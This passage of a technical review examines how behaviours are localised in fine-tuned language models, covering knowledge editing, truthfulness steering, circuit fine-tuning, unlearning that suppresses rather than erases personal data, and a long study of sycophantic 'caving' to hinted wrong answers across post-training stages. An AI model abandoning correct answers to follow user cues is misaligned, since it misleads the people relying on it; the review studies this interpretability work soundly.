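ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing also added little on measures where scores varied more. When Hase and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer instead of using ROME, the choice of layer explained 75.6% of the variance in success, and tracing added 0.2 percentage points. For ROME's success on paraphrased prompts, the choice of layer explained 27.9% and tracing added 2.4 points.

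Facts might also be so spread out that every layer holds part of them. Hase and colleagues therefore looked at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, but tracing still added only 0.2 points. They also varied the task, for example by erasing a fact or by making the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject. Tracing helped most with the noisy-subject task, which closely resembles causal tracing, but it added at most 3.2 points.

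*Does Localization Inform Editing?* proposes that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The paper describes this as puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it should matter where information enters. However, ROME computes a separate edit for each layer. Each edit only has to suit the layers that follow it, so the layers don't have to be interchangeable.

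On this account, successful edits at many layers are evidence that changing any of those layers can make GPT-J output "Sweden". They are only weak evidence of how many layers supplied "Spain", and the old fact may still be in the model.

Later work suggests that the relationship between tracing effects and editing success varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between the two was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream, where editing worked well over a much wider range of layers than tracing identified. These correlations describe the overall pattern across layers, whereas Hase and colleagues tested predictions for individual facts, so even the 0.98 correlation doesn't contradict their results. For interventions on activations, *Predictive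 Memory Localization* (2026) found that a weak trial intervention predicted the effects of stronger ones much better than localisation did.

### Steering truthfulness through random heads

A natural control for a successful edit is to repeat it at random locations. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) showed that this control can mislead if the edit is poor. They applied an existing method for making answers more truthful to Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. The method trains a simple classifier on each head's activations to tell truthful answers from false ones, selects the 16 heads where the classifier does best, and shifts their activations in the direction that separates the two kinds of answer.

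This edit worked far better on the selected heads than on random sets of 16, where it often had no noticeable effect. But the method computes the shift from the same activations that it uses to choose the heads. If the classifier does badly on a head, the shift for that head may be mostly noise, and the edit would then fail even if a better shift would have worked.

Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edit. For a chosen set $S$ of heads in a layer, it adds

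$$\langle \mathbf a,\mathbf o\rangle\sum_{h\in S}W_h\mathbf b_h$$

to the residual stream, where $\mathbf o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes, and training sets the vectors $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf b_h$ to favour truthful answers. The selected heads now did about as well as the same kind of training applied to every head. So, in many cases, did the random sets. Among 24 single heads chosen at random, five also matched training on every head, and the classifier had not done well on any of the five.

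Their conclusion that a successful edit is little or no evidence of location seems right, but the claim about single heads needs a qualification. In the formula, the set $S$ restricts where the edit writes, but $\mathbf a$ reads from every head in the layer. An edit "at" one random head can therefore use information about truthfulness from the other 31 heads. The experiment shows that many heads offer a usable way into the residual stream, but not that each could carry the behaviour by itself. Restricting $\mathbf a$ to the chosen head would be a stricter test.

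The selected heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers rather than the text it writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may matter for what the model "knows", but they don't regard the result as rigorous evidence.

They also discuss what would count as localisation. The strictest standard they consider requires the location to be unique, or at least necessary. That would suit someone who wants to monitor truthfulness by watching a few heads, but it rules out redundant storage by definition. In the last row of the table above, both paths store the behaviour, so neither is necessary.

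### Fine-tuning inside and outside a circuit

If a model can improve at a task only through the heads in its circuit, training other heads should fail. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) tested this on sentiment classification in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*. They located a circuit for the task in Indonesian, then trained the model on 25 to 100 examples in each of four related languages: Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese and Minangkabau.

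To find the circuit, they split each head's output into its average over a balanced set of examples and the deviation caused by the current text. They scored a head by how far its deviation pushes towards the right label and away from the others, and worked backwards from the output. After pruning, the circuit had about 63 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B and about 53 of the 672 in the 3-billion-parameter version. The circuit matters for the original task, since replacing its heads with their averages cut accuracy on Indonesian by 53% in the small model and 54% in the large one. Replacing the same number of random heads outside the circuit cut it by 14% and 4%.

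They then updated only the circuit's heads and the normalisation layers, about 2.4% of the parameters, and compared this with updating the same number of heads elsewhere. The table gives percentage accuracy for the 1B model, then the 3B model. Emotion and topic are other Indonesian classification tasks that the training did not include.

| Heads updated | New languages | Indonesian sentiment | Emotion | Topic |
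|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 / 30.1 | 73.5 / 56.0 | 41.3 / 34.5 | 51.3 / 20.0 |
| Circuit | 54.4 / 58.7 | 69.5 / 77.0 | 40.2 / 36.8 | 69.3 / 68.5 |
| Random, outside circuit | 53.6 / 58.7 | 70.3 / 77.1 | 36.1 / 33.5 | 64.3 / 70.3 |
| Scores near zero | 50.5 / 58.0 | 65.5 / 76.3 | 39.4 / 30.9 | 58.7 / 45.3 |
| Most negative scores | 53.2 / 59.7 | 69.7 / 76.7 | 32.9 / 34.9 | 69.2 / 58.1 |
| All parameters | 55.3 / 60.1 | 62.4 / 71.5 | 6.1 / 1.0 | 12.2 / 5.0 |

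Training random heads outside the circuit taught the model the new languages about as well as training the circuit did. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored slightly higher after updates outside the circuit (64.5%) than after updates inside it (63.5%).

Training the circuit preserved other abilities better than training random heads, but not on every test. Training random heads left emotion accuracy 3 to 4 points lower than training the circuit did, at both model sizes. It left topic accuracy 5 points lower in the small model but about 2 points higher in the large one, and Indonesian sentiment accuracy marginally higher at both sizes. Every restricted update raised topic scores well above their starting point, so "forgetting" doesn't quite describe them. Training on sentiment may have taught the models to reply with a single label, as the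 topic test requires.

The severe losses came from full fine-tuning. But the fully fine-tuned models scored 6% and 1% on the emotion test, where guessing among the five equally common labels would score 20%, so they must usually have answered with something other than a valid emotion, perhaps a sentiment label. Invalid answers don't explain all the damage to the small model, which also became much worse at predicting text. Its perplexity on Indonesian Wikipedia rose from 14 to 136, while the large model's rose only from 9.6 to 16.1. Nur'aini and colleagues also used one learning rate for all methods, which may have suited full fine-tuning poorly.

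They attribute the success of updates outside the circuit to "capacity recruitment", meaning that training gave a new function to heads that had contributed little to the task. Those heads' low ablation effects before training are consistent with this explanation, especially in the large model. But the old circuit is still there, with its heads' weights frozen, and the retrained heads might only be passing it Javanese words in a form it can use. In that case, training would have added a new input to the old mechanism rather than created a second one.

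Ablating the original circuit after training would help determine whether it and the retrained heads are redundant. If the model could still classify Javanese, the retrained heads would have become part of a route that doesn't need the original circuit. To be redundant, the original circuit would also have to be able to classify Javanese without the retrained heads. The accuracies in the table don't show whether either condition holds.

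There is also no general rule for whether it is better to train only the located part of a model. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared training only the most causally important layers of language-model agents with training them more widely. The results were opposite in a Qwen and a Gemma model, and the rule proposed for predicting which approach would work failed on other models.

### Suppressing data without touching where it is stored

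In most experiments nobody knows where the model stores the information in question. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, fixed this in advance. They divided the personal details of invented people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. When the training text concerned a person from one group, only that group's weights could change, while ordinary text could update the whole model. Details from all six groups ended up in the models, so a model can store such facts in many different sets of weights. But each group's details went into only one set, which makes this a case of many possible places and one actual place. (Each set is scattered through nearly every matrix, so it isn't a circuit.)

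Boglioni and colleagues next applied methods meant to make the model forget three of the groups. The strongest, SimNPO, suppressed email addresses in a 1-billion-parameter model nearly as well as an "oracle" method for which they had specified the weights to change. Yet SimNPO's changes were hardly concentrated in those weights. The changes distinguished them from other weights with an AUC of 0.515, barely above chance, compared with 0.915 for the oracle.

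To test whether the addresses were gone, the models were fine-tuned on details of other people and then asked for each address 200 times. The models trained with SimNPO produced some of the addresses again, and those trained with the oracle method produced fewer. The oracle method also uses a different training objective, so location may not explain the whole difference. For phone and driver's licence numbers, the two methods were equally resistant to recovery.

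Comparing the model before and after SimNPO would therefore mostly find the weights that suppress the addresses, not those that store them. The same could happen when fine-tuning trains a model not to give an answer that its weights still store.

### Where weights changed and where activations differ

When the location is unknown, researchers may look for the largest differences between two models. They can list the largest differences in weights or in activations, and in one case the two lists barely overlap. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both descend from Qwen2.5-7B, but neither was fine-tuned from the other, so their differences reflect two training histories.

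They examined channels, each of which is one number in a module's output and depends on one row of the module's weight matrix. For each channel, they measured the difference in weights and the average difference in activation over 1,500 samples, then listed the top 1% of channels (17,505) by each measure. The two lists shared 3.8% to 5.6% of their channels, compared with the 1% expected by chance. The overlap varied with the samples' subject (mathematics or science) and language (English or Arabic).

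Jin and colleagues infer that activation differences can find parameters that matter for an ability but were not trained well by fine-tuning. A simpler explanation is that many of the activation differences are inherited from earlier layers. The activation lists also vary with the prompt, and those for English mathematics and Arabic science share only 21% of their channels. The list of weight differences is the same for every prompt, so it can't match them all.

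One test of whether the activation lists are useful moved selected weights of the mathematics model towards those of the general model, to try to restore its ability in science in nine languages. Changing 4.7% of the parameters, chosen by activation differences, raised average accuracy from 12.3% to 16.0%, compared with 13.0% for a method that discards the smallest weight differences and 13.2% for one that discards differences at random. This favours using activations to choose the weights, but it is doubtful that the test measured ability in science. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the general model scored only 25.5%. The transferred weights may have mostly restored the model's tendency to give a valid answer.

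## Cue-following traced through two post-training pipelines

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta and colleagues call a hint such as "I think the answer is B" a cue, and use "caving" for a model's switch from the right option to the hinted wrong one. They intervened on activations, weights and attention patterns at successive stages of post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. Patching activations points to a few attention heads, but copying the weights of such heads between models changes almost nothing. Redundancy could explain the mismatch, as could a change elsewhere in the network that alters the heads' inputs.

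The cues took four forms: a user's suggested answer, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and a solved example that repeats the question with a wrong answer. The caving rate is the share of correctly answered questions on which adding the cue makes the model choose the cued option. Susceptibility is the rise in that option's probability, so it also captures shifts too small to change the answer.

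Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 both have public checkpoints from the intermediate stages of post-training, so researchers can compare each checkpoint with the one before it as well as with the base model. Both pipelines end with an RL stage after DPO. OLMo-2 comes in sizes of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

### The heads that reverse most switches

To find the heads, Gupta and colleagues patched each head's output at the last token from the uncued prompt into the cued one. They then patched together the eight heads that returned the most answers to the right option. This reversed 92% of the switches in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while eight random heads reversed at most 8%. In Llama, a fifth of the test cases were also used to select the heads. In two models, they selected heads with one type of cue left out, and those heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the switches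 caused by the omitted cue. The four cues therefore seem to share much of their mechanism. The effect was less concentrated in Qwen-2.5-14B, where eight heads reversed 44% of the switches and sixteen reversed 58%.

Gupta and colleagues call a head a reader if, from the last token, it usually attends most to the letter of the cued option. A writer reverses many switches when patched but usually attends most to something else. They tested whether readers act through writers, as the names suggest, only in Gemma-2-2b. Patching three early readers reversed 17 of 76 switches, but only 1 when they froze the writers so that these could not respond to the patch. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10, and 3 with the writers frozen. The writers thus pass on signals from other heads as well as the readers. A reader's attention is also an uncertain sign of cue-following, because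 a head may attend to the letter B because the model is about to answer B.

### Copying the base model's weights

If fine-tuning had built cue-following into these heads, restoring their base weights should weaken it. Gupta and colleagues tested this on three readers and three writers by copying from the base model their output weights and their query weights, which help determine where a head attends. They measured how often each model chose the cued option on a fixed set of cued prompts. In Tulu-3-8B after SFT, the rate was 80% before the copy and 81% to 82% after it. In the fine-tuned Gemma-2-2b, it fell from 100% to between 95% and 99%. Copying one whole attention layer made as little difference, as did copying the heads' key and value weights in Tulu-3.

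The patching figures of 69% to 92% come from other models, which makes the contrast with patching less direct. Tulu-3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct share a base, but their developers fine-tuned them separately. The closest comparison is in Gemma-2-2b, where patching seven heads reversed 80% of the switches caused by suggested answers, but restoring the base weights of six of those heads left caving at 95% or more.

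### How unchanged heads can carry a changed behaviour

As noted earlier, a head whose weights stay the same can pass on a change made in an earlier layer. To see how, let $x$ be the residual stream at the last token and $x_j$ the stream at position $j$. Leaving out normalisation, the head attends to position $j$ with weight $\alpha_j$ and writes

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,W_{OV}\,x_j,\qquad \alpha_j\propto\exp\!\big(x^\top W_{QK}\,x_j\big).$$

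The matrix $W_{QK}$ determines where the head attends, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it writes. Fine-tuning can change the head's output without changing either matrix, by changing $x$ or $x_j$.

Suppose a head attends only to the letters of the correct option and the cued option, and copies whichever it attends to. In the base model, the cued letter's attention score is 1 below the correct letter's, so it gets $1/(1+e)\approx27\%$ of the attention. Fine-tuning changes an earlier layer, which raises the cued letter's score to 1 above the correct letter's and its share of the attention to 73%. Replacing the head's output with its output from an uncued prompt removes the effect of the cue. Restoring the head's base weights does nothing, because fine-tuning never changed them. Patching can therefore have a large effect while the revert test shows none, even in a model with only one route.

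Real heads work much like this. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied models that abandon a correct answer after reading a persuasive passage. They found a small set of "decision heads" that copy the option they attend to, and heads in earlier layers that write the feature steering the decision heads' attention. The strongest decision head in Llama-3-8B-Instruct is head 24 in layer 17, which has the same index as the main writer that Gupta and colleagues found in its successor, Llama-3.1. Sun and colleagues compared prompts within one model, not checkpoints, so their work shows how a head's inputs can redirect it but not that fine-tuning changed those inputs.

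Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, compared the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and separated two groups of attention heads. Late heads, from layer 17 on, retrieve whichever answer the model will give, and they respond in much the same way when the right answer moves to another letter. Some earlier heads respond mainly to a stated opinion. The effects of the late heads hardly changed between the two versions (regressing instruct effects on base effects gave a slope of 1.01). The ten strongest early heads in the instruct model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

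The doubling probably overstates the change, because choosing the strongest heads in one model favours heads that are weaker in the other; the slope across all early heads was 1.33. Patching effects also don't show whether training changed the early heads' own weights or something before them. Still, the comparison places the increase before the heads that deliver the answer.

Gupta and colleagues obtained more direct evidence from a graft test, run as a positive control. They copied the SFT weights of layers 0 to 11 into the Llama-3.1-8B base. All six heads lie in layers 15 to 20, so the heads kept their base weights. Even so, the share of cued prompts answered with the cued option rose from 21% to 90%, above the full SFT model's 80%. Copying only the MLP blocks of layers 0 and 1 raised it to 57%. The larger graft also raised accuracy without a cue from 3% to 72%. Much of what it transferred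 was therefore the basic ability to answer multiple-choice questions in chat format.

### Why chat format misleads

The 3% accuracy points to a problem in many comparisons of base and fine-tuned models. A base model may never have learned to read the markers of the chat format. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model produced gibberish when given prompts in chat format. Caving can only be measured on questions a model first answers correctly, so if a base model gets few right, its caving rate is based on only those few.

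Gupta and colleagues therefore tested base and fine-tuned models in both formats. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model followed the cue, counting only questions that both versions answered correctly in that format without the cue.

| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, fine-tuned | Chat, base | Chat, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 69.9 | 62.4 | 0.0 | 62.2 |
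| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5 | 25.1 | 2.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1 | 58.4 | 0.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8 | 19.3 | 45.9 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 24.8 | 7.8 | 20.5 | 14.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.1 | 43.0 | 19.4 | 77.4 |

In chat format, fine-tuning appears to have created most of the caving in Llama and both Gemma models. But in plain text, all three base models caved more than their fine-tuned versions, although the difference for Gemma-2-2b was not significant. Only OLMo-2 caved more after fine-tuning in both formats, and its increase in plain text was not significant when the researchers scored written answers instead of letter probabilities.

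The confound had affected Gupta, Zhang and colleagues' own earlier work, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), which gave base and instruct models identical prompts so that only the weights differed. They counted 11 switches in the Llama-3.1-8B base and about 5,950 in the instruct model, and concluded that alignment tuning largely shapes susceptibility to the cues. But identical prompts aren't a neutral test if only one of the models has learned their format. It is safer to run each model in each format, as *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) does in a study of another behaviour.

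In an independent study, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints, including several from the Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 pipelines. Every base model deferred to a claim in the prompt, which agrees with the earlier finding that base models follow cues. But dropping an answer after the user objects was largely absent from base models and present in every fine-tuned one, so post-training seems to contribute to this second behaviour. The heads that Gupta and colleagues had located account for less of it in Llama, where patching them reversed 44% of such retreats, than in Gemma-2-2b, where it reversed 75%.

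### Two hundred examples without a cue

If the base model already follows cues in plain text, it may only need to learn the chat format for the same heads to affect its answers there. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base with LoRA on 200 generic assistant examples without cues. After 50 training steps, the model chose the cued option on 86% to 94% of the test prompts, depending on the sample of examples, compared with 80% for the full SFT model. Even training on 200 programming examples produced rates of 81% to 91%.

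The eight heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reversed 54% to 73% of the switches in the models trained on generic examples and 37% to 58% in those trained on code. The new caving therefore runs largely through heads that also matter in a model fine-tuned separately from the same base. This fits the view that fine-tuning often reuses old circuits. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) also found such reuse in models trained to rely on evidence in the prompt. But the LoRA adapters covered every attention and MLP matrix, so the experiment doesn't show which weight changes led the models to use these heads.

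Two experiments without any training do isolate the inputs. In one, adding eight generic dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's caving rate on a fixed set from 22% to 69%. Patching three readers and three writers reversed 53% of the switches that the turns caused. In the other, Gupta and colleagues measured the average difference between the SFT and base models' layer 12 activations at the last token of prompts without cues. They then added this difference to the base model's residual stream. The base model chose the cued option on 87% of cued prompts, versus 18% with a random vector of similar size. Every later layer kept its base weights in both experiments, so changed inputs are enough to make the existing heads follow cues in chat format.

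### Exchanging attention patterns between stages

The RL stage raised susceptibility further, with increases from the DPO checkpoint to the final one in 12 of 13 comparisons. On cues of graded strength, susceptibility rose by about 0.075 in both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, meaning the cue added about 7.5 percentage points more to the probability of the wrong option than it did at the DPO checkpoint.

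To trace this increase, Gupta and colleagues ran the same prompt through both checkpoints and recorded their attention patterns, the weights $\alpha_j$ of every head at every position. They then reran one checkpoint with the other's patterns in six middle layers, just below the lowest layer with a reader (10 to 15 in Tulu-3, 12 to 17 in OLMo-2). If $S$ is susceptibility, the fraction of the difference that the exchange moves is

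$$M=\frac{S_{\text{exchanged}}-S_{\text{receiver}}}{S_{\text{donor}}-S_{\text{receiver}}}.$$

On held-out questions with suggested answers, $M$ was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions for Tulu-3, and 0.61 and 0.62 for OLMo-2. Answers to uncued questions stayed correct.

The first set of controls failed in Tulu-3. Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance that the middle layers must move more than twice as much of the difference as any random layer set that contained no middle or reader layer. Two random sets moved 0.63 to 0.74 of the difference, and both included layer 17, which contains the main writer. When the researchers then tested layer 17 alone, it moved 0.64 to 0.68. For a second set of controls, they drew 20 new six-layer groups for each pipeline, excluding the middle, reader and writer layers. None of these groups moved as much as 0.3 in either direction.

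The second result makes a general disturbance an unlikely explanation. However, the researchers noticed the role of layer 17 on the same questions they used to measure it, and each pipeline contributed fewer than 60 questions. They also list thirteen preset rules that their results did not meet, recorded in a log without external timestamps. With two types of cue held out from the original analysis, the exchange moved 0.48 to 0.78 of the difference in the three cases where the difference was measurable.

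Exchanging attention patterns doesn't locate the changed weights, because the donor's patterns in layers 10 to 15 depend on both its weights in those layers and what its first ten layers computed. Patched activations have the same limitation. Exchanging only the queries (the part of the attention calculation that comes from the attending position) moved about half of the difference in each pipeline, but queries also depend on both weights and inputs.

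### Parallel routes or one chain

In Tulu-3, the fractions for the middle layers and for layer 17 add up to about 1.4, but exchanging both together gives only 0.88 or 0.89. By the formula from the two-path example, the interaction is about −0.5. Because the layers lie one after the other, this could reflect either two redundant routes or two links in a single chain. In a chain, changing the attention in layers 10 to 15 changes the signal that reaches layer 17, and changing the attention in layer 17 produces the effect directly.

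Comparing the two directions of the exchange distinguishes these possibilities. If the RL stage had created parallel routes, each sufficient on its own, then putting one route's new patterns into the DPO checkpoint would produce their full effect, and putting its old patterns back into the RL checkpoint would have no effect, as in the graft and revert tests.

| Patterns exchanged in Tulu-3 | Parallel routes: into DPO / into RL | One chain: into DPO / into RL | Measured: into DPO / into RL |
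|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layers | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0.73 / 0.72 |
| Layer 17 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0.64 / 0.68 |
| Both | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0.89 / 0.88 |

The measured values clearly favour a chain, but they cover only the increase at the RL stage, and averaging over questions could hide a mixture of cases. Caving in chat format originates earlier in the pipeline, so explaining its origin needs separate evidence.

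The study's best sign of redundancy comes from ablating single heads, which means replacing a head's output with its average. In four of five models, ablating the most important head identified lowered caving by at most one percentage point more than ablating a random head. Other heads may have compensated, but ablation and patching also remove different things. The late heads carry the answer itself, so patching in their output from an uncued prompt adds support for the right option, whereas an average output does not. In OLMo-2-7B, patching head 18.19 reversed 53% of the switches in the final checkpoint, while ablating it lowered caving only from 58% to 48%. Chen, Ying and colleagues got a different result by zeroing single early heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On questions where an opinion had misled the model, zeroing one head restored the right answer 44% of the time.

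The null result from copying weights is therefore weak evidence of a duplicate circuit. The graft of layers 0 to 11, the dialogue turns and the added activation vector all produce caving through heads with base weights, and a single route with changed inputs explains all three results. These results show that changed inputs are sufficient, but they don't rule out a contribution from the heads' own weight changes. SFT could have both made the heads more responsive to cues and strengthened the signal they receive, and either change alone could be enough to produce caving. Restoring only the heads' weights would then have no effect.

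A joint revert test would distinguish the two explanations. Let $r_H$ be the fall in susceptibility when we restore the earlier weights of the heads alone, $r_L$ the fall when we restore those of the middle layers alone, and $r_{HL}$ the fall when we restore both. If only the inputs changed, $r_L$ should be large and $r_{HL}$ about the same. If the two changes are redundant, $r_H$ and $r_L$ should both be small and $r_{HL}$ large. If all three are small, the relevant change is probably elsewhere, and layers 0 to 9 are the obvious place to look next, given the graft results.

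The DPO and RL checkpoints are the easier pair for this test because both can answer questions in chat format. Restoring base weights in the early layers of the SFT model could destroy that ability, and caving could fall for that reason alone. Gupta and colleagues exchanged attention patterns between the DPO and RL checkpoints but copied head weights only between base and fine-tuned models, so no pair yet has both kinds of evidence. The test would need many more than 60 questions, since the DPO and RL stages differ by only about 7 percentage points.

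## How to compare two models when circuits are redundant

No single test can locate a change in a redundant model, but a series of tests can narrow down where it is. The procedure below combines tests from the studies discussed so far, and each step guards against a particular error.

1. Choose a behaviour and a prompt format that both models can handle. A model that can't read the format will seem to lack the behaviour.
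2. Search each model for its circuit several times, with fresh prompts and random seeds. Any two searches disagree to some extent, and without this baseline the disagreement looks like an effect of training.
3. In both models, ablate each candidate component with the primary components in place and again with them removed. Ablating the candidate alone can miss a route that training strengthened while another route was still working.
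4. Graft the candidate's fine-tuned weights into the base model, and revert them in the fine-tuned model. Ablation can't distinguish a component that training changed from one that merely receives a changed input.
5. Repeat these tests on sets of candidates. If either of two changes is enough, reverting one of them does nothing.
6. Repeat them on control components and control models. Any large intervention does some damage, and any training causes some drift.
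7. Report every set of components that fits the results. If several do, naming one of them presents an arbitrary choice as a finding.

The procedure assumes that the researcher knows which behaviour to study. If not, they can look for one with model diffing methods, which compare a model before and after fine-tuning. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the logits that the two models give each possible next token and combines the differences over many contexts into ranked lists of tokens. Researchers can also have a language model describe the differences in behaviour. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that an improved version of this approach did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a few active features from a large learned set. Researchers can use either approach to choose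 what to measure, but not to decide where in the network to look.

### Two baselines for circuit overlap

The circuit search should cover both models. *Beyond Static Interpretability* argues that when a task is new to the base model, the neurons that a search finds in that model differ drastically from those that matter after training. It proposes predicting which neurons will matter after training by extrapolating from a trial fine-tuning on 1% of the data. A researcher who already has the fine-tuned model can search it directly.

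Repeated searches give a baseline for how much two circuits should overlap, but this baseline can mislead too. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of simple proofs in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. They compared circuits from an ordinary (dense) model and one with 75% of its weights held at zero, both after RL.

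The ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit had an overlap of 0.67, meaning about eight of the ten were the same. However, many heads had equal scores, and the code broke ties by the order in which it counted the heads. Breaking ties at random, with the circuits and scores unchanged, reduced the overlap to 0.03, or about one shared head in every two comparisons.

Sheng and Fu also grouped the connections by layer and type. Here the overlap between the two models was 0.16, compared with 0.78 to 0.80 for repeated searches of one model. That looks like strong evidence of a difference. But random selections matched in size to the repeated circuits already overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77 in the sparse model, and a random baseline for the comparison between models gave 0.155. A rough correction for chance is

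$$\frac{J-J_{\text{random}}}{1-J_{\text{random}}},$$

where $J$ is the measured overlap, so that 0 means chance and 1 means identical circuits. On this scale, the two models score about 0.01 and repeated searches only about 0.1. A comparison therefore needs a random baseline as well as repeated searches. The low overlap between these models also tells us little about fine-tuning, because they differ in sparsity, whereas a fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights.

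### An invented pair of models

Suppose a company fine-tunes a small model on customer-service conversations, and a researcher wants to know whether this changed how the model recalls capital cities. The prompts are sentences such as "The capital of France is", and the measure is the logit of the right city minus that of a wrong one. In plain text, the base model scores 3.0 and the fine-tuned model 3.2 (all numbers here are invented). In chat format, they score 0.2 and 3.1. The chat scores alone would wrongly suggest that fine-tuning created the ability, so the researcher uses plain text.

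Repeated searches of the base model always find the same pair of late attention heads, P. Searches of the fine-tuned model sometimes find P and sometimes another late pair, Q. The researcher ablates both pairs in both models, choosing the replacement values separately for each model so that the ablations remove a comparable amount of signal. Drawing new prompts changes the results by at most 0.1.

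| Logit difference | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Without P | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Without Q | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Without P and Q | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The fine-tuned model has a second route through Q that can replace P, but ablating P and Q separately doesn't reveal it. Ablating P alone lowers performance by 2.5 in the base model and 0.4 in the fine-tuned one, so P appears less important after fine-tuning. Ablating Q alone lowers performance by 0.1 in both, so Q appears unchanged. After P is ablated, however, ablating Q lowers performance by a further 0.1 in the base model and 2.4 in the fine-tuned one. The interaction between P and Q is therefore 0 before fine-tuning and −2.3 after it.

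However, training may not have changed Q's own weights. Q may be responding to a new signal from E, an early MLP block whose weights changed a great deal. Graft and revert tests can distinguish these explanations, but the intact models differ by only 0.2, so a graft has almost no difference to transfer. The researcher therefore ablates P in every hybrid. With P ablated, the gap between the two models widens to 2.3, with the base model at 0.5 and the fine-tuned model at 2.8.

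| Logit difference with P removed | Graft Q | Graft E | Revert Q | Revert E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Q's own weights matter | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Only the upstream change in E matters | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Duplication: either change is enough | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Joint need: both changes are required | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The relevant change is elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
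| Measured | 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

The measured values fit a change upstream of Q. The new route runs through Q, but the weights that enabled it are in E. Grafting Q and reverting E both produce a model with fine-tuned weights in Q and base weights in E, so comparing the two models also checks whether the rest of the network matters. Their scores of 0.6 and 0.7 are close, so it seems to matter little.

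Testing parts one at a time would not always be enough. The results in the fifth row would also appear if Q and E could replace each other but both depended on a change in a third part. Reverting Q and E together would distinguish the two explanations, because the score would stay at 2.8 if the relevant change were elsewhere and fall to 0.5 if Q and E were interchangeable. In the example, reverting both gives 0.5 and grafting both gives 2.8.

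Hybrids can fail for unrelated reasons, so the researcher should also check that each one still predicts ordinary text about as well as the original models. If a graft helps on some prompts and fails on others, grafting by token position may show why.

### Matched controls

A control should resemble the candidate in everything except the property under test. In the invented pair of models, the researcher removes other pairs of heads whose removal damages the base model about as much as removing P. Ablating Q in the fine-tuned model lowers the score by only 0.3 when those heads are missing, compared with 2.4 when P is missing, so Q specifically replaces P. Grafting other MLP blocks whose weights changed as much as E's leaves the score near 0.5.

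Another control is a placebo model, made by fine-tuning the base model on an equal amount of unrelated text. The researcher repeats the ablations on this model. If ablating Q without P has an effect of 0.2 in the placebo model, ordinary drift explains little of the 2.4. If the effect is 2.0, almost any fine-tuning would have opened the second route, and little of the change is specific to the customer-service data.

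Sheng and Fu give an example of how controls can weaken a claim. They identified "bridge" components, which belong to the circuit for a proof that combines several rules but not to the circuits for the individual rules. Removing all of them from a sparse model lowered its accuracy on combined proofs from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed above 99%. But when they compared smaller sets of bridge and non-bridge components, matched by type, layer and selection score, the bridge components affected combined proofs more selectively in some tasks than in others.

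### Reporting more than one location

For the invented pair, the researcher can report that the change in E is sufficient and necessary for the new route, at least on these prompts. If all four tests had given 2.8, the researcher should have reported "Q or E". If the tests had been too noisy to distinguish two rows of the table, the researcher should have reported both rows.

Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers state which kind of circuit they report, the rule and threshold they used to extract it, how they scored components and broke ties, and the random baseline. Researchers should also state the level at which they compared the circuits, such as heads or connections, and which controls they ran. For fine-tuned models, they should also state the prompt format and the replacement values used in ablations.

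### The cost of searching for pairs

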